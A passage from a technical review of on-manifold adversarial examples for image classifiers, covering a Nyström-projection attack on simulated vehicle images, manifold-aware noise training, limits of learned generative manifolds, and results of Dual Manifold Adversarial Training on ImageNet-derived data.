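The attack starts by placing the image on the estimated manifold of its class with the Nyström projection and computing the tangent directions there. It uses as many of the smoothest vector fields as the manifold has dimensions, and replaces them with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same plane. It then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels.
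2. Project the gradient onto the tangent plane, which discards its normal part.
3. Move the image along the projected gradient by a fixed multiple α of its length.
4. Apply the Nyström projection to return the image to the manifold.
5. Stop if the classifier gets the new image wrong, and otherwise start again from this image.

If the columns of V are the perpendicular unit vectors, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = P\left(x^t + \alpha\, V V^{\top}\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

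The tangent directions should change as the image moves along a curved manifold, but Mahler and colleagues use those from the starting image throughout. Updating them made no appreciable difference because the Nyström projection corrects the error.

The Nyström projection keeps the image on the manifold but, unlike the projection in ordinary PGD, does not limit how far the image can move from the original. The original label remains correct only if the estimated manifold contains no images of other classes. This is a safe assumption when the only change is the angle from which a pickup truck is seen.

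As a shortcut for future work, Mahler and colleagues also propose making the Nyström projection the classifier's first layer. The chain rule would then automatically remove the part of the gradient normal to the manifold, much as a decoder does in a latent attack.

### Attacks on simulated vehicles

The test images came from AirSim, a Microsoft simulator, and show seven vehicle types: a pickup truck, an SUV, a sedan, a dump truck, a box truck, a jeep and a forklift. The camera viewed each vehicle from 360 positions around it, one per degree of azimuth, and at 45 downward angles, from 1 to 45 degrees, for a total of 16,200 views per vehicle. Each image has 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 colour values, but against a fixed background only the two angles vary, so each vehicle's manifold is two-dimensional.

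#### An error outside the training range

In the first experiment, Mahler and colleagues trained VGG11, a standard image classifier, on all azimuths but only on down-look angles from 10 to 30 degrees. They attacked a picture of the pickup truck that was close to a decision boundary, taken at 30 degrees down-look and 100 degrees azimuth. They estimated the manifold from views with down-look angles up to 40 degrees and azimuths from 80 to 120 degrees.

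By step 5, the attack had reached an image that the classifier got wrong. Because the angles are known for every training image, the Nyström extension can estimate them for a new one. It put this image at 39.36 degrees down-look and 101.22 degrees azimuth. Mahler and colleagues had separately run the classifier on the rendered views and found that it misclassified the truck in that region of angles.

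The error that the attack produced is easy to explain, because the camera was about nine degrees higher than in any training image. But an error at that height is unsurprising, and with only two angles, it is easy to check every view and find the same errors. The attack would be more useful with many parameters. Trying 40 values for each of ten parameters would take about 10¹⁶ images, whereas a gradient search needs only a few steps.

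#### Why the steps are so large

The multiple α in this experiment was 10^6.38, or about 2.4 million, the smallest value Mahler and colleagues tried that led to a misclassification. The whole gradient had a length of about 0.001, and its tangent part was several orders of magnitude shorter. If the tangent part were a thousand times shorter than the whole gradient, its length would be 10⁻⁶, and multiplying it by 2.4 million would give a step of length 2.4. Rescaling the gradient to a fixed length first would have allowed a much smaller α.

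The gradient's tangent part is tiny partly because only 2 of the 49,152 directions are tangent. Even a random direction would have a tangent part about 160 times shorter than the whole. The gradient's tangent part was several orders of magnitude shorter than the full gradient, which suggests that the gradient was closer to perpendicular than a random direction would be. This fits Stutz and colleagues' argument that a classifier that has learned a class well has an almost constant loss along that class's manifold.

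#### A reflection mistaken for a box truck

The second experiment removed the advantage of the wider range of views. Mahler and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers on down-look angles from 20 to 30 degrees, using random backgrounds so that it would not rely on the scenery. They trained it normally for six epochs, then adversarially until epoch 100 with examples that followed the full gradient. They estimated the manifold of a luxury SUV from down-look angles of 20 to 30 degrees and azimuths of 135 to 165 degrees, all within the network's training range.

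The attack started at 20 degrees down-look and 150 degrees azimuth and reached an image that the network classified as a box truck. Images that caused such errors often showed a reflection on the side of the vehicle. Mahler and colleagues found that reflections were rare in the training data and that SUV images containing a reflection were commonly misclassified as the white box truck.

This result is more informative than the first because the error lay within the range of views on which the network had trained, and the attack led the researchers to an unexpected cause. It also shows that adversarial training with off-manifold examples had left errors on the manifold, as Xiao and colleagues had found for photographs. However, direct evaluation showed only a few such errors in this range, and Mahler and colleagues don't report a success rate over many starting images.

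### How much data the method needs

Mahler and colleagues note that the examples from the first experiment would not be valid for adversarial training, because the manifold estimate used images that the classifier never received. A classifier trained on them would benefit indirectly from this extra data, as did the classifiers in Stutz and colleagues' tests with few training images. The second experiment avoids this problem, so it could in principle have supplied training examples.

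They also caution that images of a real class typically don't vary continuously with a few parameters, so the tools need more work before anyone can apply them to real data sets. The first experiment used about 1,600 possible views to cover part of a two-dimensional manifold. A class with 20 dimensions, which is Salvatore and colleagues' estimate for CIFAR-10, would need 3²⁰ images, or about 3.5 billion, to cover every combination of just three values per dimension, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class.

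Sparse data would also make the projected images look worse, because each projected image P(x) is a weighted combination of training images. This works when neighbouring views differ by one degree, but a combination of quite different cats would look like several cats superimposed. A decoder can do better because it can learn to draw edges and textures in positions that no training image contains.

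The vector fields also become harder to compute as the manifold's dimension grows, because describing the manifold takes more eigenvectors. The spectral exterior calculus uses matrices with one row for each pair of eigenvectors, so 100 eigenvectors lead to 10,000 by 10,000 matrices.

### Random noise along a manifold

Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, did train networks on altered inputs that follow a manifold, but they chose the changes at random instead of searching for errors. Most of their experiments used surfaces in three dimensions with known formulas, so they could compute tangent directions exactly. They compared ordinary noise, which goes in all directions, with three kinds that respect the surface:

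- **Tangent noise** is ordinary noise with its normal part removed, so the point moves in a straight line along the tangent plane.
- **Geodesic noise** starts in the same direction but follows the surface, along the path that is locally the shortest.
- **Brownian noise** takes many small random steps along the surface.

Tangent and geodesic noise differ most on strongly curved surfaces. On a circle of radius 1, a tangent step of length 1 ends 0.41 outside the circle, while a geodesic step of the same length follows the circle and ends 57 degrees further round.

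Adding noise to a network's inputs during training tends to flatten its output. A small change ξ alters the output f by about ξ · ∇f, and the network can keep its loss low under many random changes only if this product stays small. If ξ is tangent to the surface, the normal part of the gradient drops out of the product. Jacobsen and colleagues showed that training with tangent noise of variance σ² is then approximately the same as adding the penalty

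$$R = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_n \left\|\nabla_{\text{tangent}} f(x_n)\right\|^2$$

provided the network already fits its training targets. With ordinary noise, the penalty contains the whole gradient.

They trained a three-layer network to predict a number at each point of a surface, using 200 training points (40 for one deformed sphere). The table gives the error relative to training without noise, so values below 1 are improvements. Each entry is the average of five runs at the best noise level for that method, with its standard error.

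| Surface | Ordinary noise | Tangent noise | Geodesic noise | Brownian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 0.91 ± 0.10 | 0.98 ± 0.14 | 1.00 ± 0.16 | 1.00 ± 0.16 |
| Squeezed sphere | 1.01 ± 0.15 | 0.94 ± 0.17 | 1.01 ± 0.16 | 0.96 ± 0.18 |
| Deformed sphere | 1.08 ± 0.26 | 1.10 ± 0.23 | 1.00 ± 0.25 | 0.92 ± 0.23 |
| Thick torus | 0.99 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.09 | 0.99 ± 0.08 | 0.98 ± 0.09 |
| Thin torus | 1.24 ± 0.24 | 1.13 ± 0.24 | 1.10 ± 0.21 | 1.13 ± 0.18 |
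| Swiss roll | 1.00 ± 0.19 | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.47 ± 0.06 | 0.46 ± 0.06 |

The Swiss roll is a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, and the network had to predict the position along the spiral. Ordinary noise can push a point towards the next layer of the roll, where the correct answer is quite different. Noise that follows the surface avoids this problem, and it more than halved the error. Geodesic and Brownian noise also worked over a wider range of noise levels.

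Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that geometry-aware noise helps on strongly curved surfaces in general, but their evidence comes almost entirely from the Swiss roll. Their second example is the deformed sphere, where the 8% improvement has a standard error of 23 points and is too uncertain to support the conclusion.

The improvement there is consistent with the results of Srinivas and colleagues, whose classifiers lost accuracy only when training flattened them strongly along the manifold. With 200 training points, many functions fit the data, and a mild preference for flat ones can remove wiggles that the data do not support. Jacobsen and colleagues did not compare random noise with an adversarial search on the same surfaces, so it is unclear whether searching for errors would have helped more.

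In the version published in January 2026, Jacobsen and colleagues extend the method to learned manifolds and report similar trends on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They get the manifold from a generative model or an autoencoder, so the method again depends on a trained network. They report on their conference poster that the noise improved results when the network had far more parameters than the training data required. Training with noise also consistently beat training on decoded digits without it. In other cases, the difference between the learned manifold and the real one reduced the benefit.

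## What goes wrong when the learned manifold is inaccurate?

A learned manifold can differ from the real one in three ways. If the decoder produces images that resemble no member of the class, the classifier learns patterns it will never need, which is Stutz and colleagues' objection to regular adversarial examples. If the decoder cannot produce some of the real images in the class, the attack cannot find the classifier's errors on those images. If it produces images of another class, they have the wrong label, so the classifier learns a mistake from them.

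### Examples that cross into another class

In *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele used a single VAE-GAN for all classes instead of one per class. They cut the latent budget from 0.3 to 0.1 to keep each example within its class, but some of the altered EMNIST digits still turned into other digits. They conclude that the examples crossed class boundaries too often to be useful, so training on them slightly lowered clean accuracy instead of raising it.

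A small budget doesn't prevent this because the KL penalty packs the codes of all ten classes into the space that one class would otherwise fill. Suppose the code were a single number with a standard normal distribution, divided equally among ten classes. A class next to the centre would occupy the codes from 0 to 0.25, and about 80% of its codes would lie within 0.1 of another class. A longer code gives the classes more room, but the attack can still find codes of another class where random changes would mostly miss them. It searches for the change that most raises the loss for the original label, and turning a 4 into a 9 raises that loss a lot.

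### Poor images of clothes and faces

Using a separate generator for each class keeps the labels correct only if each generator has learned its class well. Stutz and colleagues also tested their method on CelebA, where the task was to classify faces as male or female. They describe most of the on-manifold examples as "not very realistic", and the benefit of training on them diminished, as it had on Fashion-MNIST.

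A shortage of images does not fully explain the inaccurate manifolds. CelebA had about 90,000 training images per class, while EMNIST, where the method worked, had 24,000. Faces are harder to model because they vary in more ways than digits do, and the same is probably true of clothes.

Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, used a diffusion model to estimate the dimension of each class. Near the manifold, the model's denoising directions point back towards it, so the number of independent denoising directions estimates the number of normal directions. The remaining directions are tangent, and their number is the estimated dimension. The estimates were 66 to 120 for the digits of MNIST and 125 to 596 for the classes of Fashion-MNIST, while Stutz and colleagues' codes had only ten numbers. If these estimates are even roughly right,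 the decoders could not reproduce most of the ways real images vary. Ten numbers were still enough to help on EMNIST, so a few directions may account for most of the variation that matters to a classifier.

Encoding and decoding an image can damage it considerably before any attack begins. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) passed test images through variational autoencoders and gave the unperturbed outputs to a classifier. It recognised 99 of 100 MNIST digits but only 39 of 100 CIFAR-10 images, although its accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images was 86%. On ImageNet, a classifier recognised 14 of 100 decoded teddy bears.

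### Why a continuous decoder fills gaps

If a class consists of separate pieces, some inaccuracy remains even with perfect training. A decoder is continuous, so a small change to the code cannot make its output jump. If the codes form one connected region, the outputs do too.

Suppose a class consists of two arcs of a circle of radius 1, a top arc from 30 to 150 degrees and a bottom arc from 210 to 330 degrees. A decoder maps a number t, drawn from a standard normal distribution, to a point. It covers the top arc when t is below −0.05 and the bottom arc when t is above 0.05. Between these values, its output has to move from one arc to the other. The nearest ends, such as (−0.87, 0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5), are 1 apart, so the output follows a path at least 1 long through a region where the class has no members.

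Only 4% of random codes fall in this gap, so a sample of the decoder's output would look fairly good. But an attacker who may change t by up to 0.3 can reach the gap from the 27% of codes between −0.35 and 0.35. The classifier was trained on no real examples there, so the search may well find an error. A steeper decoder would cross the gap over a narrower range of codes, but even if that range shrank to almost nothing, the attacker could still reach it from 24% of codes.

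Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) proved a version of this for noisy data in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*. They assume that the codes come from a mixture of normal distributions and that the classes lie far apart compared with the noise. If the mixture has fewer components than the data manifold has pieces, a continuous generator must assign substantial density to some points that are very unlikely under the real distribution.

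Their remedy is to give each piece its own component. In their two-class experiments, the two components had centres 5 apart and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the midpoint was five standard deviations from either centre. The decoder still produces outputs between the pieces, but from codes that almost never occur and that cannot be reached from a typical code within a small latent budget.

Jang and colleagues tested this on three simple data sets in the plane: two half-circles, three spirals and two concentric circles. They moved points 0.2 off the manifold and used the generator to project them back. With too few components, the projected points ended up an average of 0.65, 1.52 and 0.70 from the originals. With one component per class, the distances fell to 0.15, 0.44 and 0.18. Part of this improvement came from a better search, because only the class-aware version started a separate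 search on each class's piece.

### Do real classes form separate pieces?

In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown and colleagues used this limitation of decoders to test whether the classes of a data set are disconnected. If they are, one autoencoder per class should produce better images than a single autoencoder for all classes. They gave both set-ups the same amount of computation. As a control, they trained separate autoencoders on random subsets of the data. This control has as many extra parameters, but its subsets do not correspond to classes. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better.

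| Data set | One model | One model per class | One model per random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| SVHN | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

The results for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are good evidence that the classes are disconnected. On SVHN, random subsets did at least as well, so the result is not evidence either way. On CIFAR-100, separate models did much worse. Brown and colleagues suspect that 500 images per class are too few, but splitting the images at random did not cause the same drop. Dividing CIFAR-100 into ten clusters of similar images instead gave 134.3, better than the single model.

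These results do not show that each class is a single piece. Sevens written with and without a crossbar might form two pieces, and a decoder trained on all sevens would then produce images in between the two. Brown and colleagues also note that some classes, such as the 1s and 7s of MNIST, may be connected. In that case, even a decoder trained only on 1s could produce 7s.

They also found that classifiers tend to be less accurate on the CIFAR-100 classes that have more dimensions. The correlation is weak, at about −0.26, but it suggests that a learned manifold may be least accurate for the classes where the classifier most needs help. Matching the code length to each class's estimated dimension helped on artificial data whose two classes had very different dimensions, but it did not clearly improve the generated images on real data sets.

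### How many images does manifold estimation need?

Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2010), in *Minimax Manifold Estimation*, worked out how quickly the best possible method can approach an unknown smooth manifold as the number n of noisy samples grows. In the worst case, the error shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-2/(2+d)}$$

where d is the manifold's dimension. The error here is the largest distance from any point on either manifold, true or estimated, to the other manifold. The number of pixels does not appear in the rate, so higher resolution alone does not slow it.

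Halving the error requires 2^{(2+d)/2} times as many samples, where d is the manifold's dimension. The factor is 4 for a two-dimensional manifold, such as the views of one of Mahler and colleagues' vehicles, and 2,048 for 20 dimensions. A CIFAR-10 class with 20 dimensions would need about 10 million images instead of 5,000. For 66 dimensions, Kiani and colleagues' lowest estimate for a digit, the factor is about 17 billion.

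Real generators do better than we would expect from these figures, probably because images have more structure than an arbitrary smooth manifold. For example, *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) models distant pixels as independent, given the pixels between them, which makes the distribution easier to learn. But the largest error is a more appropriate measure for adversarial training than for ordinary image generation. A generator with a few bad regions still produces mostly good random samples, but an attacker may target the bad regions.

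The manifold's total size matters as well as its dimension. Kiani and colleagues constructed smooth one-dimensional curves that wind through exponentially many corners of a high-dimensional cube, and proved that standard learning algorithms need exponentially many steps to learn some simple networks on them. No realistic number of samples can cover such a curve. On a ten-dimensional sphere, by contrast, 1,000 training points were enough for every input dimension they tried.

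The dimension should be much easier to estimate. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) cites a proof that, for well-behaved manifolds, the probability of a wrong estimate falls exponentially with the number of samples. In practice, different methods give very different estimates. One based on the distances between neighbouring images gives ImageNet 25 to 40 dimensions, fewer than Kiani and colleagues found for a handwritten 1. Digits can hardly vary in more ways than photographs of a thousand kinds of object, so at least one method must be far off. The neighbour method tends to underestimate. Brown and colleagues applied it to pictures of golden retrievers that a generator had made from codes of 120 numbers, and it estimated 22 dimensions, although the generator may not have used all 120 numbers fully.

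### Checking whether the label is still true

Kindermans and Staats could recompute the label of every altered curve, but photographs and handwriting need a different check. The simplest one measures how far a generated image is from real data. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared two such automated checks with the judgement of 220 people. Both use a variational autoencoder trained on real images, which reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly. They accept an image if its reconstruction is good enough.

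The checks agreed with people 78% of the time on whether an image belonged to the data set's domain, for example whether it showed a house number. They were much too strict with the MNIST digits from one generator. Nearly two-thirds failed, apparently because the background was not completely black, although people could read most of these digits. The checks were too lenient with ImageNet pictures from another generator. All 20 passed, but the two people who judged each picture agreed with each other on only ten, and rejected four of those.

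Even a perfect check of this kind would not test whether an image still belongs to its original class. One generator, Sinvad, alters the latent code of a variational autoencoder until a classifier errs. Riccio and Tonella started it from pictures of the digit 5. On SVHN, people accepted 90% of the results as house numbers, and both automated checks accepted all of them. But only 9% of the accepted images still showed a 5, compared with 58% on MNIST. Sinvad has no tight latent budget, so it probably changes the class much more often than a careful latent attack would, but these results show that a realistic image can easily have a false label.

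Checking an image's class requires estimating the posterior, the probability of each label given the image. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the posterior from the image's density under a separate model of each class. If the density under the model of fives is 20 times that under the model of sixes, and negligible under the others, the probability of a 5 is about 95%. A normalizing flow can compute these densities, but a decoder with a ten-number code needs an added noise model to do so, because almost no real image lies exactly on its surface. However, the class models can share the errors of the generator being tested. Checking with a second classifier has a similar problem, since an adversarial example often fools several networks.

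Human labels are therefore the most reliable check, but nobody can collect them for every example in a training run. A practical compromise is to label a random sample for each class and reduce the latent budget where too many labels change. Researchers also need to ask which class the image shows, not just whether it looks real, because an image that looks altered can still have the right label. In *SCOOTER* (2025), 346 people judged whether images looked unaltered, and they could tell real images from those produced by each of the six attacks, three of which used diffusion models. GPT-4o consistently flagged the images from four of the six attacks, so an automated screen could reduce the human work but would miss some kinds of alteration.

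### Do diffusion models remove these failures?

By 2024, diffusion models had considerably improved generated photographs but not generated digits. Maryam and colleagues compared three kinds of generator by changing each generator's codes until a classifier misclassified the image, then asked people what the images showed. The table gives the share of these images that people both recognised as valid and assigned to the intended class, for the larger of two initial step sizes.

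| Data set | Variational autoencoder | Generative adversarial network | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36% | 44% | 14% |
| SVHN | 12% | 18% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 7% | 43% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 64% | 27% | 53% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 60% | 44% | 86% |

The autoencoder's ImageNet percentages are based on 14 and 25 images, because the classifier recognised so few of its decoded images to begin with. The diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, was pretrained on colour images and then adapted to each data set, which may explain its poor digits. The search had no fixed latent budget and doubled its step whenever it made no progress, so a bounded attack should produce fewer false labels. Still, more than half of the best generator's CIFAR-10 images would have been unsuitable for training.

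Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that diffusion models still produce images unlike any real example. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* gives the example of hands with extra fingers. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) describes one cause. Diffusion models tend to interpolate between separate groups of real images, a problem similar to the gap between the two arcs.

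A one-dimensional case shows how this can happen. Suppose every real data point is either −1 or 1, with equal probability, and the model has to remove noise of standard deviation σ from a value x. The best estimate of the original is

$$\tanh\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

When σ is 0.2, this estimate rises from −0.99 to 0.99 as x goes from −0.1 to 0.1. The rise is steeper with less noise. A neural network tends to smooth out such a steep rise, so near the middle it returns values between −1 and 1, and the sample can end up where there are no data.

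*Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) finds that this happens more often with DDIM, a common procedure that adds no randomness while generating an image. DDPM adds fresh noise at each step, which can push a sample out of the region around the midpoint. This is a drawback for latent attacks on diffusion models, which rely on procedures without randomness. Such procedures are also continuous functions of their starting noise, so the argument about connected outputs applies to them.

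*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) traces some of these errors to unstable regions where the learned manifold has dimensions that the data lack. It proposes a correction that lowers the local dimension during generation and reports fewer hallucinations. An attack could use such a correction too, but testing it on random samples would not show how well it works when an attack searches for the remaining bad regions.

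Fewer hallucinations would not guarantee correct labels either. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) defines a hallucination as a sample where the density of real data is close to zero. This definition doesn't cover a perfect 6 that began as a 5, or a model's failure to produce some kinds of 5. A text prompt that names the class helps with the label, and a setting called the guidance scale controls how closely the image follows the prompt. Maryam and colleagues note that a higher setting may reduce the diversity of the images, so stronger protection against false labels can mean missing more real variation.

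## Does training on on-manifold examples protect against small pixel changes?

Training on on-manifold examples alone gives almost no protection against pixel attacks. A better generator would not change this, because on-manifold examples contain no information about how a classifier should respond off the manifold. Researchers have therefore combined them with ordinary adversarial examples. On images that a generator had redrawn, the combination gave higher clean accuracy than normal training and nearly the same robustness as ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 photographs, most of the drop in clean accuracy caused by adversarial training remained.

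### A weight that on-manifold training never changes

Suppose each input has two coordinates, a position t along a straight manifold and a distance n from it. All real data have n = 0. A linear classifier computes

$$f(t,n) = a\,t + c\,n$$

and predicts the label y, which is +1 or −1, from the sign of f. Its loss L(yf) falls as yf rises. Training adjusts the weight c according to the derivative

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = y\,n\,L'(yf)$$

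which is zero whenever n is zero. An on-manifold attack changes t but keeps n at 0, so the derivative stays zero however thorough the attack is. The weight c keeps the random value it had before training.

A pixel attacker can change n as well. If the attacker may move the input a distance ε in any direction, the most damaging move lowers yf by ε times the length of the weight vector. Adversarial training on pixel changes therefore minimises the average of

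$$L\left(y\,a\,t - \varepsilon\sqrt{a^2+c^2}\right)$$

This is the two-coordinate case of a formula that Javanmard and Mehrabi use for linear classifiers. Reducing the size of c now lowers the loss, so training pushes c towards zero. This does not reduce clean accuracy, because predictions on real data depend only on a and t.

If a = 1 and c = 5, an input at t = 1 with the label +1 gives an output of 1. An attacker with ε = 0.3 can lower the output by 0.3 × 5.1 = 1.53, to −0.53, which makes the classifier wrong. With c = 0, the attacker can lower it only to 0.7. Javanmard and Mehrabi's theorem for linear classifiers shows the same effect. If a share s of the squared weights is normal to the manifold, their condition for a vanishing boundary error multiplies ε by 1/√(1−s). In this example s is 25/26, so the normal weight multiplies ε by 5.1.

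Only the normal weight can shrink without harm, since the classifier needs the weights along the manifold. Like adversarial training, weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared size of the weights, can remove the normal weight. Srinivas and colleagues point out that weight decay makes a linear model's weights a combination of the training inputs. If those inputs all have n = 0, the combination does too, so c is zero.

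### The same effect in two-layer networks

In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved a version of this for small neural networks. Their network has m hidden units, each of which multiplies the d input values by its weights, adds up the results and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's output is a fixed combination of the units' outputs. Training changes each unit's weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so if those inputs lie in a linear subspace, the part of the weights perpendicular to it never changes.

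Suppose r of the d input directions are normal to the data, and k of the m units have a nonnegative input sum for the input x₀. With standard random starting weights, the normal part of the trained network's gradient is almost certainly at least

$$\left\|\nabla_{\text{normal}} N(x_0)\right\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{r}{2d}}$$

For 3,072 input values, a 20-dimensional subspace and half of the units active, this is about 0.5. To a first approximation, a step of length 4 perpendicular to the subspace is then enough to cancel an output of 2. This step is small compared with the whole input, which has a length of about 55 if each value is around 1 in size.

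A large gradient does not guarantee that the prediction flips, because hidden units can switch on or off as the input changes. Melamed and colleagues therefore also proved that a single normal direction can flip the prediction for any input in the subspace, provided that enough of the units active for that input push the output towards the other label. Only the size and sign of the step depend on the input. The proof requires far more normal directions than hidden units, so with the dimensions above it covers networks with at most eight hidden units, but they regard this as a limitation of their technique.

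The result helps fill a gap in Shamir and colleagues' dimpled manifold model, which lacks a proof that training makes the output change steeply as inputs move off the data. In this setting, the random starting weights already cause this steepness and nothing removes it, so training does not have to produce it.

It also suggests two simple remedies. Smaller starting weights shrink the normal gradient proportionally. Weight decay multiplies the normal weights by a constant slightly below 1 at every step, but this can be slow. With a step size of 0.1 and a typical penalty of 0.0005, a tenfold reduction takes about 46,000 steps. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights with a three-layer network on MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Attacks that left the subspace then had to move the inputs further to cause errors, while attacks confined to it needed about the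 same distance as before.

Photographs do not fit the theorem exactly. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variation, but the rest is spread over the other directions, so training does affect the weights in those directions a little. If the manifold is curved, examples from one part of it can also constrain the classifier in the normal directions at another part. On a circle, for example, the normal direction at one point is the tangent direction a quarter of the way round. Melamed and colleagues leave the curved case open, and experiments are needed to determine whether on-manifold training protects real classifiers.

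Stutz and colleagues had already run such an experiment on letters and digits. On-manifold training did not change the success rate of pixel attacks. Compared with regular adversarial training alone, combining the two methods raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. They describe the combination as a way to control the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

### Dual Manifold Adversarial Training

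In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) tested the combination on larger and more varied images. A learned manifold usually misses part of each photograph, which makes results hard to interpret, so they changed the photographs to fit the manifold.

Lin and colleagues selected 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs from ten broad groups of ImageNet classes. They trained StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network, on photographs of this kind. For each selected photograph, they then searched for the code w whose generated image g(w) resembled it most, minimising the pixel differences plus a measure of perceptual difference. They replaced every photograph with its generated version and called the result On-Manifold ImageNet. Every image in it lies exactly on the generator's manifold and has a known code.

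Dual Manifold Adversarial Training computes two adversarial examples for each image, one by changing the pixels and one by changing the code, and adds their losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\left(\theta,\ g(w_i)+\delta,\ y_i\right)\ +\ \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty\le\eta} L\left(\theta,\ g(w_i+\lambda),\ y_i\right)\right]$$

The pixel budget ε is 4/255 and the latent budget η is 0.02. Unlike Stutz and colleagues' main method, Lin and colleagues use one generator for all ten classes, so only the small latent budget keeps a perturbed image in its original class. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers with five attack steps per example and tested them with fifty.

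| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under the pixel attack | Under the latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel examples | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| On-manifold examples | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

On-manifold training raised clean accuracy by 3.4 points, but the pixel attack still succeeded on almost every image, as expected from the linear example. These networks were also trained with weight decay, which evidently was not enough to protect them. Under a weaker, single-step attack, the on-manifold network classified 21.68% of images correctly, compared with 2.59% for the normal one. That result alone would have been misleading, because the apparent robustness disappeared when the attack used fifty steps.

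Training on pixel examples gave little protection against on-manifold examples. The second row is identical to the ImageNet figures that Xiao and colleagues report, so they are probably the same measurements.

The combined method's clean accuracy is 3.2 points higher than that of normal training, and its accuracy under the pixel attack is only 1.0 point lower than that of pixel training. The gap under attack grows to 2.1 points when an image counts as correct only if three different pixel attacks all fail on it.

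#### Did the accuracy cost disappear?

Comparing the combined method with on-manifold training alone is a better test of whether the pixel examples reduce clean accuracy than comparing it with normal training. The latent examples would have raised clean accuracy without any pixel examples, so the combined network could be both more robust and more accurate than a normally trained one even if the pixel examples lowered its accuracy.

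That difference is only 0.1 points in the table. The supplement to *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* is clearer because it varies one budget while keeping the other fixed. As the pixel budget rose from 1/255 to 4/255, clean accuracy fell from 79.84% to 77.96%. As the latent budget rose from 0.005 to 0.02, clean accuracy rose from 76.24% to 77.96%. So the pixel examples still reduced clean accuracy, and the benefit from the latent examples was larger.

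When Lin and colleagues added latent examples to TRADES, a more robust method, clean accuracy rose from 69.88% to 73.17%, but this was still 1.6 points below normal training. Accuracy under the pixel attack fell from 46.06% to 42.57%.

The data set also made the task fairly easy. The ten classes are broad, and the pixel budget is half the usual one for CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 1.4 points here, compared with about 8 to 10 points for similar networks on CIFAR-10, so there was little lost accuracy to recover.

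The generator's training data may also overlap with the test images. According to the supplement, StyleGAN trained on the source collection's 77,237 original training photographs. The collection had only 3,000 original test photographs, so at least 4,200 of Lin and colleagues' 7,200 test images must have come from the original training set. The main paper instead describes StyleGAN as modelling only the 69,480 training photographs. If the supplement is right, the latent examples could have benefited from information about the test images, although the classifier never trained on those images directly.

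### Results on the original photographs

Images generated by StyleGAN lose fine detail, so a classifier that works on them might fail on the real photographs they replaced. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested their networks on the original test photographs, without retraining. The fog attack in the last column adds haze to the image and searches for the most damaging pattern.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under the pixel attack | Under the fog attack |
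|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.21% | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| Pixel examples | 71.08% | 37.32% | 23.28% |
| On-manifold examples | 73.88% | 0.35% | 32.34% |
| Both | 74.72% | 34.63% | 36.25% |

The order of the methods on clean accuracy is encouraging, but normal training is at a disadvantage. All four networks had trained on generated images, and the normal one lost 7.5 points on real ones. In practice, people would train a photograph classifier on photographs, and the comparison includes no such network. The combined method's 7.5-point lead over normal training is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy the method loses. The gap in pixel robustness between pixel training and the combined method also grew, from 1.0 to 2.7 points.

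### Fog, snow and other attacks absent from training

Stronger evidence for the combined method comes from attacks that none of the networks had trained on. Besides fog, Lin and colleagues used snow, elastic warping, wavy textures (Gabor noise), and changes to an image's JPEG-compressed form. They also used pixel attacks that limit the length of the change (L2) or the sum of its absolute values (L1) instead of the largest change to any one value. The table gives percentage accuracy on the generated test images.

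| Training method | Fog | Snow | Elastic | Gabor | JPEG | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Pixel examples | 19.8 | 46.4 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 10.2 | 42.0 | 21.2 |
| On-manifold examples | 22.4 | 28.4 | 48.7 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 14.7 |
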